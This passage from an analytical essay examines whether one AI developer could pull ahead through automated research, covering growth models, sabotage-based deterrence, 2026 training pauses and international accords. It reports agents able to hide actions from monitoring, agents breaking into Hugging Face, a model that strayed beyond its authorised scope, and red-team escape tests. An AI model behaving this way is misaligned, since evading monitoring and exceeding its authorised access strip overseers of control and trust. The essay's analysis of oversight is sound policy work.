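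This argument applies better to medicine than to AI research, most of which happens on computers. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett rely on the shortage of chips for experiments. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment at 0.7. If research labour and computing power were as hard to substitute for each other, and both were equally important, unlimited automated labour could raise research effort only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

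If they are right, a local takeoff becomes much less likely. The leading company would have to sell its AI to customers everywhere to profit from it, and rivals could study it at every step. Most of the benefit from research also goes to people who didn't pay for it, which is the same leakage that worried Davidson. The effects would be what they call "diffuse and salient", with many people losing their jobs before AI research took off. AI would already have visibly transformed the world by then, making it hard to build a lead in secret.

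By late 2026, events had partly contradicted the order they expected. AI was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, while about a fifth of American businesses reported using it at all. But their prediction concerns the full automation of AI research, which is much harder than automating part of it.

In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call an intelligence explosion implausible, but they still expect the economy eventually to double every year or two. They co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work in general, so they have a commercial stake in this view. Because owning the robots matters as much as inventing them, growth that fast could still favour one country.

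### Feedback between research and the rest of the economy

Research and the wider economy could also accelerate each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research raises productivity in others. For instance, better software can help people design chips, and better chips can help people write software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

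A made-up example shows why the combination matters. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software leads directly to another 0.8%. This loop would die out on its own. But if the same 1% also makes chips 0.5% better, and each 1% improvement in chips makes software 0.5% better, the route through chips adds another 0.25%. The total is then 1.05%, which is enough for growth to sustain itself, although neither route would be enough alone.

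In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields produce a singularity within six years. A singularity here means a date at which the equations give an infinite result, as Solomonoff's do. The paper also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

An economic explosion is more plausible in this model than in studies of software alone, because the software loop doesn't have to be strong enough by itself. But the model is less encouraging for a company that wants to pull ahead in secret. In the made-up example, a company that kept its software to itself would have a loop strength of only 0.8, unless it also owned a chip industry. To get the other 0.25, it would have to let chip makers use its AI and then buy their better chips, which they could also sell to its rivals.

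## 2025 to 2026: whether rivals and governments would let one project run ahead

A company would probably need many months to speed up its research and then build enough factories to overtake the rest of the world. Anyone who could stop or slow the project during that time could keep it from getting ahead.

The developer might stop after an accident or because its staff no longer trusted the AI. Its own government could regulate the project or take it over, and other states could sabotage it. Rival companies have fewer options, but they can lobby for rules or offer to slow down if the leader does.

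The effect of a pause depends on who takes part. Suppose one company is seven weeks ahead and a pause lasts seven weeks. If only the leader pauses, it loses its lead. If all the companies pause, the lead stays at seven weeks, unless the followers use the time to study the leader's products. If only the followers pause, the lead grows to fourteen weeks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument that other states would intervene comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that other great powers have a reason to stop any state that tries to build AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because that state could dominate all the others if it succeeded and kept control of the AI, and would put everyone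 in danger if it lost control.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain dominance because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on how such a conflict would escalate, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks by mistake. They don't trust a voluntary halt to AI development. They also oppose a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, because they expect rivals to notice it and respond.

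When the United States had a nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union stole secrets and built its own bomb, but did not sabotage American plants. That is some evidence against the argument that rivals would sabotage a leading AI project. But a hacker can damage a training run from another continent without starting a war, which was not possible with a uranium plant in 1946.

A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detecting one is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but a software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms and need no new chips, so the buildings might look the same as they did the year before.

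A rival that did notice might still respond too late. Suppose it can detect an acceleration only once the pace of research has doubled. On Chan and colleagues' figures, that happens about nine months after full automation, when the leader's software is about six times as efficient as at the start. If the rival then takes six months to confirm the acceleration and decide how to respond, the leader's software will be about 76 times as efficient as at the start by the time the rival acts.

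MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also doubts that sabotage would set a rival back much. A missile can destroy a building full of chips, but the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. The paper adds that nobody has said clearly which activities would trigger an attack, and that governments may behave unpredictably because the stakes are so high and the facts so uncertain.

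Deterrence may also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that hardware and algorithms would keep improving under MAIM, so a project that once needed an enormous data centre might later fit into one that is easy to hide. If developers also learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the paper argues that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

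In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That is plausible, but a state willing to intervene may lack the information to act in time. Deterrence between states also does little to prevent one American company from pulling ahead of another, unless a foreign government sees the leading company as a threat.

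### What outsiders can see

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could lead rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. Rivals need only believe that an explosion is coming, so poor information could lead a state to attack a project that was no threat. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear whether and how they would try to deter each other from scaling up automated research.

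A government might also lose the ability to control a company on its own territory. Chan and colleagues write that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A company with secret access to far better AI could use it to persuade important officials. A government with such access could automate much of its own work and would then need fewer people to cooperate if it tried to seize more power.

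Outsiders wouldn't see most of this at first, because companies use their newest AI internally before they sell it. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws, including those of California and New York, either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or don't specify what the company must measure. They suggest that companies report how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

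Some evidence suggests that outsiders with access can find real problems. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

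Governments would also have to decide which measurements should make them act. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found them divided on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company's pace of progress has not doubled. A limit on the pace itself would be closer to the danger, but pace is much harder to measure.

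### What the developers stopped in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

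This condition makes some sense for a company worried about falling behind, and it calls for restraint in the case that matters most for a local takeoff, when one developer is far ahead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If the top three companies all adopted such a policy but were within a few weeks of each other, it would not require any of them to stop.

Accidents led to several pauses later in the year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped much more.

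| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
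| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |

The dates for August come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the September pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models, but without internet access during training.

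OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was separate. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can still use a shelved model for its own research, so withholding it does not necessarily slow the company down. About seven weeks after the report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

It isn't clear that rivals gained anything from OpenAI's pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause, and Artificial Analysis scored it above GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic must have done most of the work on it before the pause began. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, 11 days of progress amounts to less than half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

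The same pause would set a company back much further during an intelligence explosion. If research were going ten times as fast, 11 days would equal almost four months of progress at today's pace. A company might therefore be least willing to pause alone when a pause mattered most. More accidents could test that willingness. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

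### Promises to set a common pace

On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together, so that none would have to give up its position. He wanted independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

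Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The only firm commitments were therefore to give outside evaluators access. The evaluators could reveal that a company was speeding up, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not promised to slow down if this happened.

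On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor may make it harder for a company to hide what it is doing, but none of these measures limits how quickly a company improves its AI.

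Companies have some legal duties. New York's RAISE Act, one of the reporting laws that Chan and colleagues find inadequate for internal research, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company can't drop a legal duty when competition gets harder, the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Chan and colleagues propose going further by making companies meet safety requirements before they continue, or by limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Such a limit would directly prevent a fast takeoff at any company that obeyed it.

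In late November, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay urging researchers to leave the "default path" to superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

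### The United States and China

Rules that apply only to American companies would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the talks would begin by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

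Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

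None of this limits research. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump telling reporters afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins".

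The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. If a Chinese data centre failed, the United States could use the channel to say it was not responsible. But a government that feels less threatened also has less reason to sabotage a rival's project, so better communication could give the leading project more time. To stop a local takeoff without violence, the two countries would need an agreement on the pace of research and a way to verify compliance.

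### Interventions that help the leader

Governments can also widen a lead. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. A government that believed it was in a race might instead combine several companies' chips in a single project. In the core equation with λ = 0.6, a project with three times the computing power improves about 1.9 times as fast if nothing else changes. Combining the chips would end any lead one of those companies had over another, but it could widen the country's lead over the rest of the world.

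Secrecy would keep rivals from copying such a project. It would also make it harder for foreign states to know when to intervene and for the country's own citizens to object. But a project that looked military might alarm other governments sooner.

A joint pause could create a large lead if one member cheated, because its rivals would stop work they would otherwise have continued. Suppose several companies agree to stop for six months, but the one that is seven weeks ahead secretly continues at its usual pace. That company ends the pause almost eight months ahead. If its AI has made research ten times as fast, its six months of work equal five years of progress at the old pace.

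Chan and colleagues want tools for checking compliance to be ready before anyone needs them. They also suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with the option to pause particular jobs. Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors would have to tell whether the chips inside were being used to serve customers or to train the next model.
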